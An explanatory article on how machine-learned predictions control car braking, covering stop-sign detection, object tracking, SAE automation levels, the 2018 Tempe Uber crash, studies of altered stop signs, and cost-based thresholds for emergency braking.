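# Machine-learned predictions that control physical systems around people, with stop-sign recognition and car braking as examples

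## How a prediction becomes an action

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour engineers fit to example data instead of writing as rules. Its output is a prediction, a claim about the present or near future, such as "stop sign, score 0.8". Often a person reads the prediction and decides what to do, but in some machines the prediction directly controls a motor, valve or brake. Most people encounter such machines in cars. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, lists self-driving vehicles, avionics, traffic control and mobile robots among the fields where engineers now apply deep learning, the family of methods behind most modern image recognition.

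Suppose a car is 60 metres from a stop sign and approaching it at 50 km/h. A camera behind the windscreen takes perhaps 30 images a second, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A learned model turns each image into a list of objects, each with a box around part of the image, a label ("stop sign") and a score between 0 and 1. One image is weak evidence, so a tracker combines the detections from successive images into a single object with a position and a speed. A planner, the software that chooses the car's next path and speed, works out whether the sign applies to this road and where the car should stop. A brake controller turns the planned speed into brake pressure, measures how fast the car is slowing, and corrects for a slope or a wet surface. Before any braking, the car covers about 46 centimetres between images, so the sign is slightly larger in the next image, and the process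 repeats.

Human drivers do the same work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers, divides real-time driving into subtasks that correspond well to these stages: detecting, recognising and classifying objects; preparing and carrying out a response; planning manoeuvres; and controlling speed and steering. Software can perform some of these subtasks while a person performs the rest. The tracker, planner and brake controller can be hand-written code rather than learned models, although some newer designs replace most of the chain with one end-to-end model, which maps sensor data to a path or to the controls.

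Automatic emergency braking (AEB) follows the same steps. A camera, which many systems combine with radar, detects an object such as a stopped car or a pedestrian. The software uses distance and speed to predict whether the vehicle will hit it. If a collision seems imminent, the system brakes by itself.

### An icon or a brake command

When a car detects a stop sign, it can display a picture of the sign or brake. Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, a page of an owner's manual, includes stop signs among the signs that appear on the driver's display, along with speed limits and "do not enter". Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a feature that works while the car's cruise control or automatic steering is on. It uses the forward cameras and GPS data to slow the car for stop signs and for every traffic light it detects, including green ones. The car slows without the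 driver's confirmation, but it then stops at a red line drawn on the display unless the driver confirms that it should continue.

Sign recognition can fail in ordinary situations. Toyota's manual page *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* lists among the causes stickers on the back of the vehicle ahead, signs that resemble a type the system knows, and speed limits meant for trucks or for a road running alongside. If the mistake only appears on the dashboard, the driver looks up, finds no sign and carries on. If the same output controls the brakes, the car slows on an open road with another vehicle behind it.

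A person no longer catches errors before they take effect. A supervising driver can still override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but only once the car has begun to slow. The decision also has a deadline. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. Stopping from 50 km/h over 60 metres takes 1.6 m/s², which is gentle. If the model first detects the sign only 20 metres away, the car needs 4.8 m/s², close to the 5 m/s² that United Nations rules require of an emergency braking system.

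Missed stops and unneeded stops can now also cause physical harm. A car that misses a stop sign drives into the junction, and Tesla warns that an unneeded stop at a green light may confuse other drivers and lead to a collision, injury or death. Finally, the action changes the next input. A car that has braked takes its next image from a different place and at a different speed than if it had kept going, and the traffic around it has reacted in the meantime.

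### Scores, errors and tests

To build a stop-sign detector, engineers collect many road images in which people have marked the signs. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be millions or billions, to reduce a "loss function", a measure of the objects it misses, misidentifies or puts in the wrong place in those images. The National Academies point out that the loss rarely reaches zero, and that even a loss of zero would not guarantee correct predictions on new images from the road. The model's predictions therefore remain approximate, and the rest of the car has to allow for their errors.

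The score is meant to express the model's uncertainty, but it may not be a true probability. A score is calibrated when it matches how often the detections are correct, so 800 of every 1,000 detections scored 0.8 should be stop signs. If only 600 are, the model is overconfident, and a planner that treats 0.8 as an 80% probability will act on nonexistent signs twice as often as its designers expected.

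In a false positive, the model detects something that is not there, for example by labeling a round red sticker on a van as a stop sign. If this error triggers the brakes, the result is false braking, which the press calls phantom braking. In a false negative, or miss, the model fails to detect something that is there. Tesla lists several causes: a tree or large vehicle hides the sign, the road bends sharply or climbs a hill, something covers the camera, or the car follows another too closely. Map data can only partly fill in for the camera, since Tesla says that even the latest maps lack some stop signs. Designers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the score at which the car acts. A system that requires a score of 0.95 will make fewer false stops but miss more signs than one with a lower threshold.

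The National Academies compare the error rates of machine-learned models with the failure rates safety engineers usually demand. An error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while existing methods can deliver failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The Academies consider this gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The two figures are not quite comparable, because one counts errors per photograph and the other counts failures of a whole subsystem. A car approaching a sign gets more than a hundred images of it, so a tracker can recover from a single bad frame. But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. A branch that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next thirty, and averaging over those frames won't correct the error. The Academies conclude that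 designers must plan for substantial uncertainty in what the system perceives, which seems right even if the comparison overstates the advantage of the older methods.

A learned model cannot be trusted on inputs unlike its training data, and current methods have trouble detecting such inputs. One response is to restrict the system to the roads, speeds, weather and light its makers designed it for, which SAE calls its "operational design domain". S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) gives an example from Germany, where the first systems that let drivers take their eyes off the road worked only on approved motorways, in good weather, at up to 60 km/h.

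Testing is complicated because a model that controls a car affects its own later input. Suppose engineers record a drive in which a human stops at a stop sign, then run a model on the images. Even if the model misses the sign in every frame, the recording still shows the car stopping, because in this open-loop test the model's output doesn't affect what follows. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the output moves the vehicle, so the same miss lets the car roll into the junction, and the next images show crossing traffic. Open-loop tests are inexpensive to run and can cover huge numbers of recorded scenes. They count errors well enough but show little about the consequences.

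### Who is driving

Driver assistance is automation that a human driver must supervise at all times. Automated driving needs no human supervision within stated conditions. SAE divides driving automation more finely, into six levels numbered 0 to 5.

| Level | SAE's name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives | A car without cruise control, with or without AEB |
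| 1 | Driver assistance | The system steers or controls speed; the driver does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises | Systems from Tesla, Ford and BMW |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives in stated conditions; the person takes over on request | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
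| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives in stated conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop unaided | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives in all conditions | None by early 2026 |

Several of the examples, and the statement that nothing had reached Level 5, come from *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference note on the levels in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant.

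The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The test depends on what the person is expected to do, so SAE International still considers someone who ignores the road while cruise control is on to be the driver. At Level 3, the person may look away but must respond when the system signals for help, and the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. The levels apply to the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next village.

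This scale does not cover automatic emergency braking, because SAE International reserves "driving automation" for systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis. Emergency braking acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. Warnings are excluded for a similar reason. Tesla's stop-sign feature, which operates through cruise control or automatic steering, counts as driver assistance. A learned model can therefore fully control the brakes for two seconds in a car that the standard places at Level 0.

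Kim (2026) criticises the SAE standard for making no allowance in its language for non-experts, even though the media and the public now use its levels too. The levels also affect liability. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2. Along with Level 3's high cost and weak demand, this is one reason carmakers have been focusing on hands-free versions of Level 2. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and S&P expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. Carmakers are moving towards cars in which software does more of the braking while a person remains responsible for it, sometimes with very little time to catch a mistake.

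### From speed-limit icons to automatic braking

Sign recognition entered production cars in 2008 as a convenience. The Vauxhall Insignia of the 2009 model year showed the driver the current speed limit, and the BMW 7 Series followed in 2009 and the Mercedes-Benz S-Class a year later. These early systems read only the round speed-limit signs common in Europe. Some methods of finding a sign in an image searched for characteristic colours and shapes. Learned models became more common after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat all earlier methods on ImageNet by a wide margin. The National Academies treat that result as the turning point for computer vision.

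Cars that brake for signs came later than cars that only display them. In March 2020, about twelve years after the Insignia's icon, the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2020) reported that Tesla had begun sending its stop-sign and traffic-light feature to an "early access" group of owners who try out new software.

Automatic emergency braking has a separate, older history that began with radar. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, so a car can use it to predict a collision without recognising anything in an image. Cadillac built a prototype with radar in its nose in the late 1950s but judged it too expensive to manufacture. Honda put automatic braking into production on the Inspire in 2003. Its system first sounded an alarm and lit a warning, then tugged at the driver's seat belt. It applied the brakes by itself only when it predicted that a crash was unavoidable, in order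 to soften the impact.

In 2006, Mercedes-Benz introduced partial automatic braking, at up to about 0.4 g, for drivers who did not react to the warnings. In 2009 it added full braking roughly 0.6 seconds before impact, which is about eight metres away at 50 km/h. By then the prediction of a crash is nearly certain to be right, but the brakes have little time to slow the car. A system that brakes earlier can prevent more crashes, but it has to act on a less certain prediction. Forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake, has stayed in cars alongside automatic emergency braking (AEB), although the two are associated with different effects in crash records. The European Union has required AEB on new car models since 2022.

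## From camera frames to a tracked object

A detector processes each image without using earlier ones. It often draws several boxes around the same sign, so the software drops those with low scores and keeps only the highest-scoring box in each group that overlaps heavily.

The height of a box gives a rough distance. In a simple camera model, an object of height *H* at distance *d* appears *fH*/*d* pixels tall, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000 and the sign is 75 centimetres tall, it appears 12.5 pixels tall at 60 metres and 37.5 pixels tall at 20 metres. If the detector draws the box one pixel too tall, the software places the sign 4.4 metres too close when it is 60 metres away, but only half a metre too close when it is 20 metres away. Early estimates are therefore poor, and the software has to combine many of them.

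### Matching, predicting and correcting

The tracker first matches new boxes to known objects. Many trackers use the overlap between boxes, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 40-pixel squares offset sideways by 4 pixels have an overlap of 0.82. With 12-pixel squares, the same offset gives an overlap of only 0.5, so small, distant signs are harder to match. When several objects are in view, the tracker chooses the pairing with the best total overlap and leaves a box unmatched if it fits nothing well. It compares each new box with the object's predicted current position instead of its old one, which makes a match more likely.

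That prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate and a variance, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Take a stopped car ahead, at distance *d*, with a closing speed of *v*. Between two images the filter reduces the distance by *v* times the time elapsed, about 46 centimetres at 50 km/h. It also raises the variance a little, because either car may have changed speed. When the next measurement arrives, the filter corrects its prediction:

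new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), where *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

*P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts 40 metres with a typical error of 1 metre, and the camera measures 42 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. Then *P* is 1, *R* is 4 and *K* is 0.2, so the new estimate is 40.4 metres. The estimate moves only a fifth of the way towards the camera's measurement because the measurement is less reliable than the prediction. The variance falls to (1 − *K*) × *P*, or 0.8.

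If the detector misses the car in the next image, the filter predicts again without correcting. The car stays in the tracker's list, with a new predicted position and a larger variance.

The same formula combines measurements from different sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. If a radar with a typical error of 0.2 metres measures 40.1 metres, *K* rises to 0.95 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the radar's figure. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, can also supply precise distances. Deciding whether the radar echo and the camera's box come from the same object is often the hard part. The camera matters most for stop signs, because radar and lidar can locate a metal plate but cannot read it. A detailed map of where signs stand can help, because the system can give a weak detection more weight at a junction where the map shows a sign.

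In its standard form, the filter assumes that measurement errors are independent from one image to the next. But if the detector always draws its boxes 5% too small, every distance comes out about 5% too long. The filter's variance still shrinks with each measurement, so the calculated uncertainty keeps falling even though the distance is still wrong.

### When a track begins and ends

A tracker that accepted every box as a real object would fill its list with false positives. Most trackers therefore create a track only after several detections, which leaves the car less distance in which to stop, and delete it only after several misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares three such settings. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese technology company Baidu, creates a track after four consecutive detections and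 deletes it after six consecutive misses. Autoware.AI, another driving system, uses three and five, and a tracker from the research literature uses four and forty.

The number of misses allowed before a track is deleted makes a large difference. Suppose a detector finds an object in only 10% of frames, each independently of the others. The chance that it misses the object in all of the next six frames is 53%, so the Apollo rule may well delete the track within a fifth of a second. The chance that it misses the object in all of the next forty is 1.5%.

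Wang and colleagues also measured how often detectors found stop signs at different distances, using both ordinary signs and signs altered to prevent detection. Between 15 and 20 metres, an older detector called YOLO v2 found one altered sign in 34.6% of frames and the ordinary sign in 31.3%, so the low rate reflects the detector's short range rather than the alteration. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car covers those five metres in 0.37 seconds, enough for about 11 frames at 30 frames a second. If frames were independent, the chance of missing the altered sign in all of them would be 0.654 to the power of 11, or about 1%.

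But one detection is not enough to create a track, and on the same assumption, the chance of getting four in a row somewhere in those 11 frames is only about 8%. These five metres matter more than most because the car in the study needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and YOLO v2 detected almost nothing beyond 20 metres. When Wang and colleagues compared different alterations to the sign, they kept only the speeds at which the car always stopped for the ordinary sign, which for YOLO v2 meant only 25 mph.

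Real frames are not independent, because the light, background and viewing angle barely change in a thirtieth of a second. In the extreme case, where all 11 frames succeed or fail together, the chance of missing the sign in every frame rises from 1% to 65%. The chance of creating a track also rises, from 8% to 35%, because the detections come in unbroken runs. The actual chances lie somewhere between these extremes, and we can't calculate them from the detection rate alone.

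### Altered stop signs

Altered signs are a severe test of tracking because detectors miss them so often. In an early study, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed small printed signs from two distances. With one kind of alteration, the detector found the signs 45% as often as unaltered ones at half a metre, but 96% as often at a metre and a half. They concluded that altered signs posed little danger to a moving car, which would misread them only within a small range of distances. Later researchers made signs that fooled detectors over longer ranges, and they usually reported success as the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

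Wang and colleagues tested whether those misses would make a car run the stop sign. They filmed full-size signs beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often each of four detectors found them in each stretch of about five metres. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner and a brake controller. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination of sign, detector and speed. The altered signs suppressed between 5% and 71% of detections, but the car never crossed the stop line.

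The tracker compensated for the detector's misses. The detector, YOLO v3, missed one altered sign in 62% of frames between 20 and 25 metres from the sign, but found it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At 30 mph, the car did not have to brake until it was about 15 metres away, and by then the tracker had created a track for the sign. Misses closer to the sign did not last long enough for the tracker to delete that track.

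The 71% figure overstates the alteration's effect. It averages YOLO v2's results over distances up to 45 metres, but YOLO v2 could not detect even the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. Over the same distances, it missed the ordinary sign in 66% of frames. The other detectors had longer ranges, so their results are better evidence that a tracker can keep following a sign despite misses caused by an alteration.

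Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) had found much the same in another set of simulations, reported in *SoK*, a review of attacks on driving software. They tested three kinds of altered sign in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. Two kinds never caused a violation, and the third did so only at 10 mph, the lowest speed tested. At 30 frames a second, a car covers ten metres in about 67 frames at 10 mph, compared with 22 at 30 mph, so at the lower speed the sign stayed hidden long enough for the tracker to delete it. Shen and colleagues also cite an estimate that suppressing even 98% of detections may not be enough to affect tracking.

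That protection often failed when Wang and colleagues designed signs to account for the whole vehicle, including its tracker and braking distance. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. Against the newer detector YOLO v5 at 35 mph, they rose from none of ten runs to all ten, although the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose only from 41% to 62%. With a different detector and at a lower speed, a sign missed in 71% of frames never caused a violation. The car's response depends on whether it has a track when it needs to start braking.

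Braking strength also matters, because a car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where detection is weaker. Most of these runs allowed firm braking. When Wang and colleagues limited the car to 3.4 m/s², one of the older signs caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with the Apollo tracking rule and 50% with Autoware's. With a limit of 6 m/s², it caused none. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the deceleration, so the gentler limit lengthens it from about 20 metres to 36.

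Tracking also protected pedestrians less. In simulated runs, the car hit the pedestrian about 47% of the time when their T-shirt had an older pattern meant to prevent detection, and 82% of the time when it had a newer one.

The simulations probably favoured the tracker because they dropped detections at random within each stretch of road, as if frames were independent. Real misses tend to come in succession, and six in a row are enough to delete a track under the Apollo rule. The finding that older altered signs caused no violations is therefore less secure than ten clean simulation runs per combination might suggest.

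### Memory in production cars

Some cars avoid the problem of deleted tracks by storing a sign's location until they have passed it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found this in cars on sale in the United States. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory. A typical tracker would have deleted the sign's track within about three seconds.

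This kind of memory makes a real sign harder to hide, but it also makes the car continue to expect a stop sign after a brief false positive, such as one caused by a sticker on a passing van. To keep a real sign out of memory, an alteration has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. Suppose there are five such moments and the deception has a 50% chance of working at each. If the moments are independent, the real sign stays hidden 3% of the time and the false one enters memory 97% of the time. Using rates measured on a detector they had full access to, the researchers estimated that one published method would succeed 45% of the time at hiding a sign and 88% of the time at creating a false one.

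In tests on the cars themselves, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration had no effect, with three runs of each. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason, but their results support this only weakly. Just two of the four car models could read stop signs. The one without stop-sign memory was never fooled, while the one with it was fooled in every run of two combinations. Differences between the detectors may explain more than memory does. The tests took place at 5 mph in a rooftop car park and checked whether the right sign appeared on the dashboard, so they did not directly measure braking.

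A more recent simulator study seems to contradict the finding that cars stop for altered signs. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 85 km/h. It stopped about four metres before an ordinary sign but about ten metres beyond an altered one. Since the car applied constant braking in both cases, it must have started braking roughly 15 metres later for the altered sign, a delay of about 0.6 seconds.

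The two simulated cars worked differently. The one in the 2025 study began to brake when a single detection passed a confidence threshold, and the study describes no tracker or memory. The altered sign lowered the detector's score, so the car had to get closer before the score passed the threshold. The car was also going much faster than the 25 to 35 mph of the earlier tests, and it couldn't brake harder to make up for braking late.

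A tracker alone might not have prevented the overrun, because it helps only after the car has first detected the sign. A rule that waits for four detections would have added a short delay. When Romano Martinez and colleagues kept the same detector but made the braking depend on speed and distance, the car stopped seven metres before the altered sign. Adding a second camera at the side of the car also prevented the overrun. They report only one stopping position for each condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary. The two studies are still compatible, because a car can tolerate many missed frames if it detects the sign early enough, but even a short delay can cause an overrun when the car has no spare stopping distance.

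### The Tempe crash

A tracker needs to store little more than a stop sign's position, because the sign stays in one place, but for a pedestrian it must also store movement. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did, second by second.

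The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and several cameras, and it carried a detailed map of the route. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

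Uber's software combined data from the sensors to label each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It used the label to help predict the object's path. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Normally it also used the object's earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new.

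| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
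| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres from the point of collision, and a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But the software never built a stable record of her moving across the road. Each time it changed her label, it discarded its record of her earlier motion. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new record, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car or a cyclist.

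The software also never labeled her a pedestrian. The correct label might not have been enough, because Uber had not designed the system to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. The system could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured speed, and only if the label stayed the same. The NTSB considered this a risk Uber should have anticipated. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed this way.

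At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

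Other limits would have weakened the response even without the delay. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching the maximum would take 1.4 seconds, longer than the time remaining before impact. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not use it to reduce the severity. When the delay ended, with 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

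The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the woman's decision to cross there, and weak supervision by the state of Arizona.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active and 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency,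 so most of its advantage came from braking immediately.

Uber changed both parts of the design before it returned to public roads in December 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it could brake to soften a crash it could not prevent. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests. The company reported no rise in false alarms, though it was testing at no more than 25 mph. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, it identified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the software included other improvements, the result does not show how much of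 the gain came from keeping her earlier positions.

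## Deciding when to brake

Once the tracker has estimated an object's distance and closing speed, the car has to decide when to brake. The physics of stopping sets the latest moment at which braking can prevent a crash. How likely a crash must be before the car brakes depends on the harm that would result from failing to brake for a real collision and from braking unnecessarily.

### Stopping distance and time to collision

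A car travelling at speed *v* covers *v* × *t* metres during the delay *t* between the decision and the moment the brakes take hold. It then slows at a steady deceleration *a*. This takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the car covers another *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The total is:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

If the delay is 0.3 seconds and the deceleration is 7 m/s², a car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) travels 4 metres during the delay and 13 while braking, about 17 metres in all. At 60 mph, the distance travelled during the delay doubles to 8 metres and the braking distance quadruples to 51, for a total of about 59.

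| Deceleration | From 30 mph | From 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 22 m | 80 m |
| 7 m/s² | 17 m | 59 m |
| 9 m/s² | 14 m | 48 m |

The lowest figure is the minimum braking demand that *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) allows for an emergency system. The highest comes from a newer version of the same rules, which the Australian Government's consultation draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces. That version describes a dry road with good grip as one that allows braking at 9 m/s², or at the car's design maximum if that is lower.

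The formula treats grip and speed as known. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) instead simulated 12,000 stops from around 108 km/h with a braking command of 6 m/s², varying the initial speed, friction, slope and air resistance. The stopping distance ranged from 44 to 134 metres, with a mean of 79.2. A car that started braking at the mean distance still had about a 47% chance of a collision. To cut that chance to 1%, it had to start braking 31.9 metres earlier. These figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumed, but any designer who works from the average stopping distance accepts a nearly even chance of a collision. Braking 32 metres earlier also means deciding about a second earlier, when there is more time for the situation to resolve without braking.

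Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. For a stationary obstacle, the car has to act when the time to collision falls to *t* + *v*/(2*a*), which is 1.3 seconds at 30 mph and 2.2 seconds at 60 mph in the example above. A fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds would be slightly early at the lower speed and much too late at the higher one.

Time to collision is more misleading when the vehicle ahead is also braking, because it assumes a constant closing speed. The US federal rule for AEB, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes a test of this case. Two cars travel 12 to 40 metres apart at the same speed, either 50 or 80 km/h, and then the one in front brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g. When it starts braking, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite.

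Suppose the gap is 12 metres and the front car immediately brakes at 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s². A second later the gap is 9.5 metres and the closing speed is 4.9 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 1.9 seconds. But the closing speed is still rising, and a following car that does nothing will hit the other in 1.2 seconds. To get the right answer, the software has to include the front car's deceleration:

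gap = closing speed × time + ½ × deceleration of the front car × time²

The tracker must estimate that deceleration from small changes in speed, so it is usually the noisiest number in the calculation.

Emergency braking systems can also fail at low speeds. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) simulated a car with such a system following another car that brakes. The system missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. In all 75, the car was slowly approaching a stopped car, and both of the system's measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until the cars touched.

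Regulators differ in how early they require a car to brake. The original 2020 text of the UN rules allows a car approaching a stationary one at 60 km/h to hit it at up to 35 km/h. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can meet that limit by starting 18 metres away, 1.1 seconds before the predicted impact. The US standard, which covers most light vehicles built from September 2029, allows no contact from speeds up to 80 km/h, even if the driver does not brake. To meet it, a car with a 0.3-second braking delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s² must trigger the brakes 42 metres away, 1.9 seconds before the predicted impact. Cars built to the US standard will therefore have to brake on less certain predictions.

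### The cost of each mistake

Two seconds before a possible crash, nobody can be sure it will happen. A pedestrian walking towards the road may stop at the kerb, and an inattentive driver may look up and brake. Let *p* be the probability of a collision if the car does not brake. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) assigns one penalty to each false alarm and another to each missed collision, then looks for the alarm with the lowest expected penalty, an approach that also works for deciding when to brake.

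If the car does not brake, its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. If it brakes, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false, assuming that the braking prevents the collision. Braking is cheaper when the second figure is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false braking, the car should brake whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%. When *p* is just above either threshold, most brakings would be false, but braking would still do less harm on average than not braking.

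Braking does not always prevent the collision. If it removes only half of the harm, the benefit is only half of C_miss, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. Other things being equal, braking late takes a higher probability to justify than braking early, because it prevents less of the harm.

The rule also compares braking now with never braking, but a car with distance to spare can wait a tenth of a second for another image. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) addresses this with two tests. Every 0.2 seconds, the software predicts a range of future positions for the pedestrian and calculates the probability of a collision. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the software divides the time the car needs to brake by the time to collision and triggers an emergency stop only when the ratio exceeds 0.99.

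A threshold of 0.5 would be justified only if hitting a pedestrian were no worse than stopping needlessly, which is hard to defend. The threshold does less harm in practice because predictions made at the last moment tend to be clearer, so fewer of them fall between 1% and 50%. But the car would do no emergency braking for a pedestrian who really has a 30% chance of stepping out.

The harm from failing to brake and the harm from braking falsely both depend on the situation. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so a crash at 60 mph involves four times the energy of one at 30 mph. False braking does little harm on an empty road, but a driver following 15 metres behind at 60 mph is only about half a second away. If the following car makes false braking five times as harmful, the 1% threshold for braking rises to nearly 5%. A system that cannot detect cars behind it has to use one compromise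 threshold whether or not a car is following.

False braking can also do harm later by leading drivers to switch the system off, since it then misses every hazard. Both versions of the UN rules state that false warnings and false braking should not be frequent enough to encourage this. The UN rules permit an off switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on the next time the car starts. US rules in the eCFR ban such a switch, with a few exceptions that include police vehicles and towing, so US drivers annoyed by false braking will have fewer ways to avoid it.

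Putting numbers on all this is difficult. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) point out that machines acting in the physical world have so many possible outcomes that it is nearly impossible to list them, let alone ask people to rate the harm of each. They add that the loss functions used in training measure an abstract distance between a prediction and the truth, not injury or death. A detector trained in the usual way therefore has no information about which of its mistakes would hurt someone, so the designer has to add that information to the step that decides whether to brake.

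### Scores that match the road

The cost rule works only if the model's scores are calibrated. Suppose the model estimates a 0.5% chance of a collision when the true chance is 2%. The car does not brake, even though the expected cost of continuing is about twice that of braking.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that acting on a calibrated score is the best a decision maker can do with that score alone. The proof groups together all cases with the same score. If the model is calibrated, the share of collisions in each group equals the score, so the calculated loss for each action is its true average loss in that group. The action with the lower calculated loss is then the right choice for the group as a whole. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) stresses that this guarantee holds for every loss function. A car could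 therefore use the same calibrated score with a 1% threshold on an empty road and a 5% threshold with a lorry close behind.

The guarantee covers averages, not individual cases. For example, in a group of pedestrians with a score of 2%, half might be looking at their phones and have a 4% chance of being hit, while the other half are waiting for the car to pass and have no chance of being hit. The score is calibrated, but the car brakes for everyone when it only needs to brake for half of them. A model that detected phone use would do better because the car could brake only for the pedestrians at risk.

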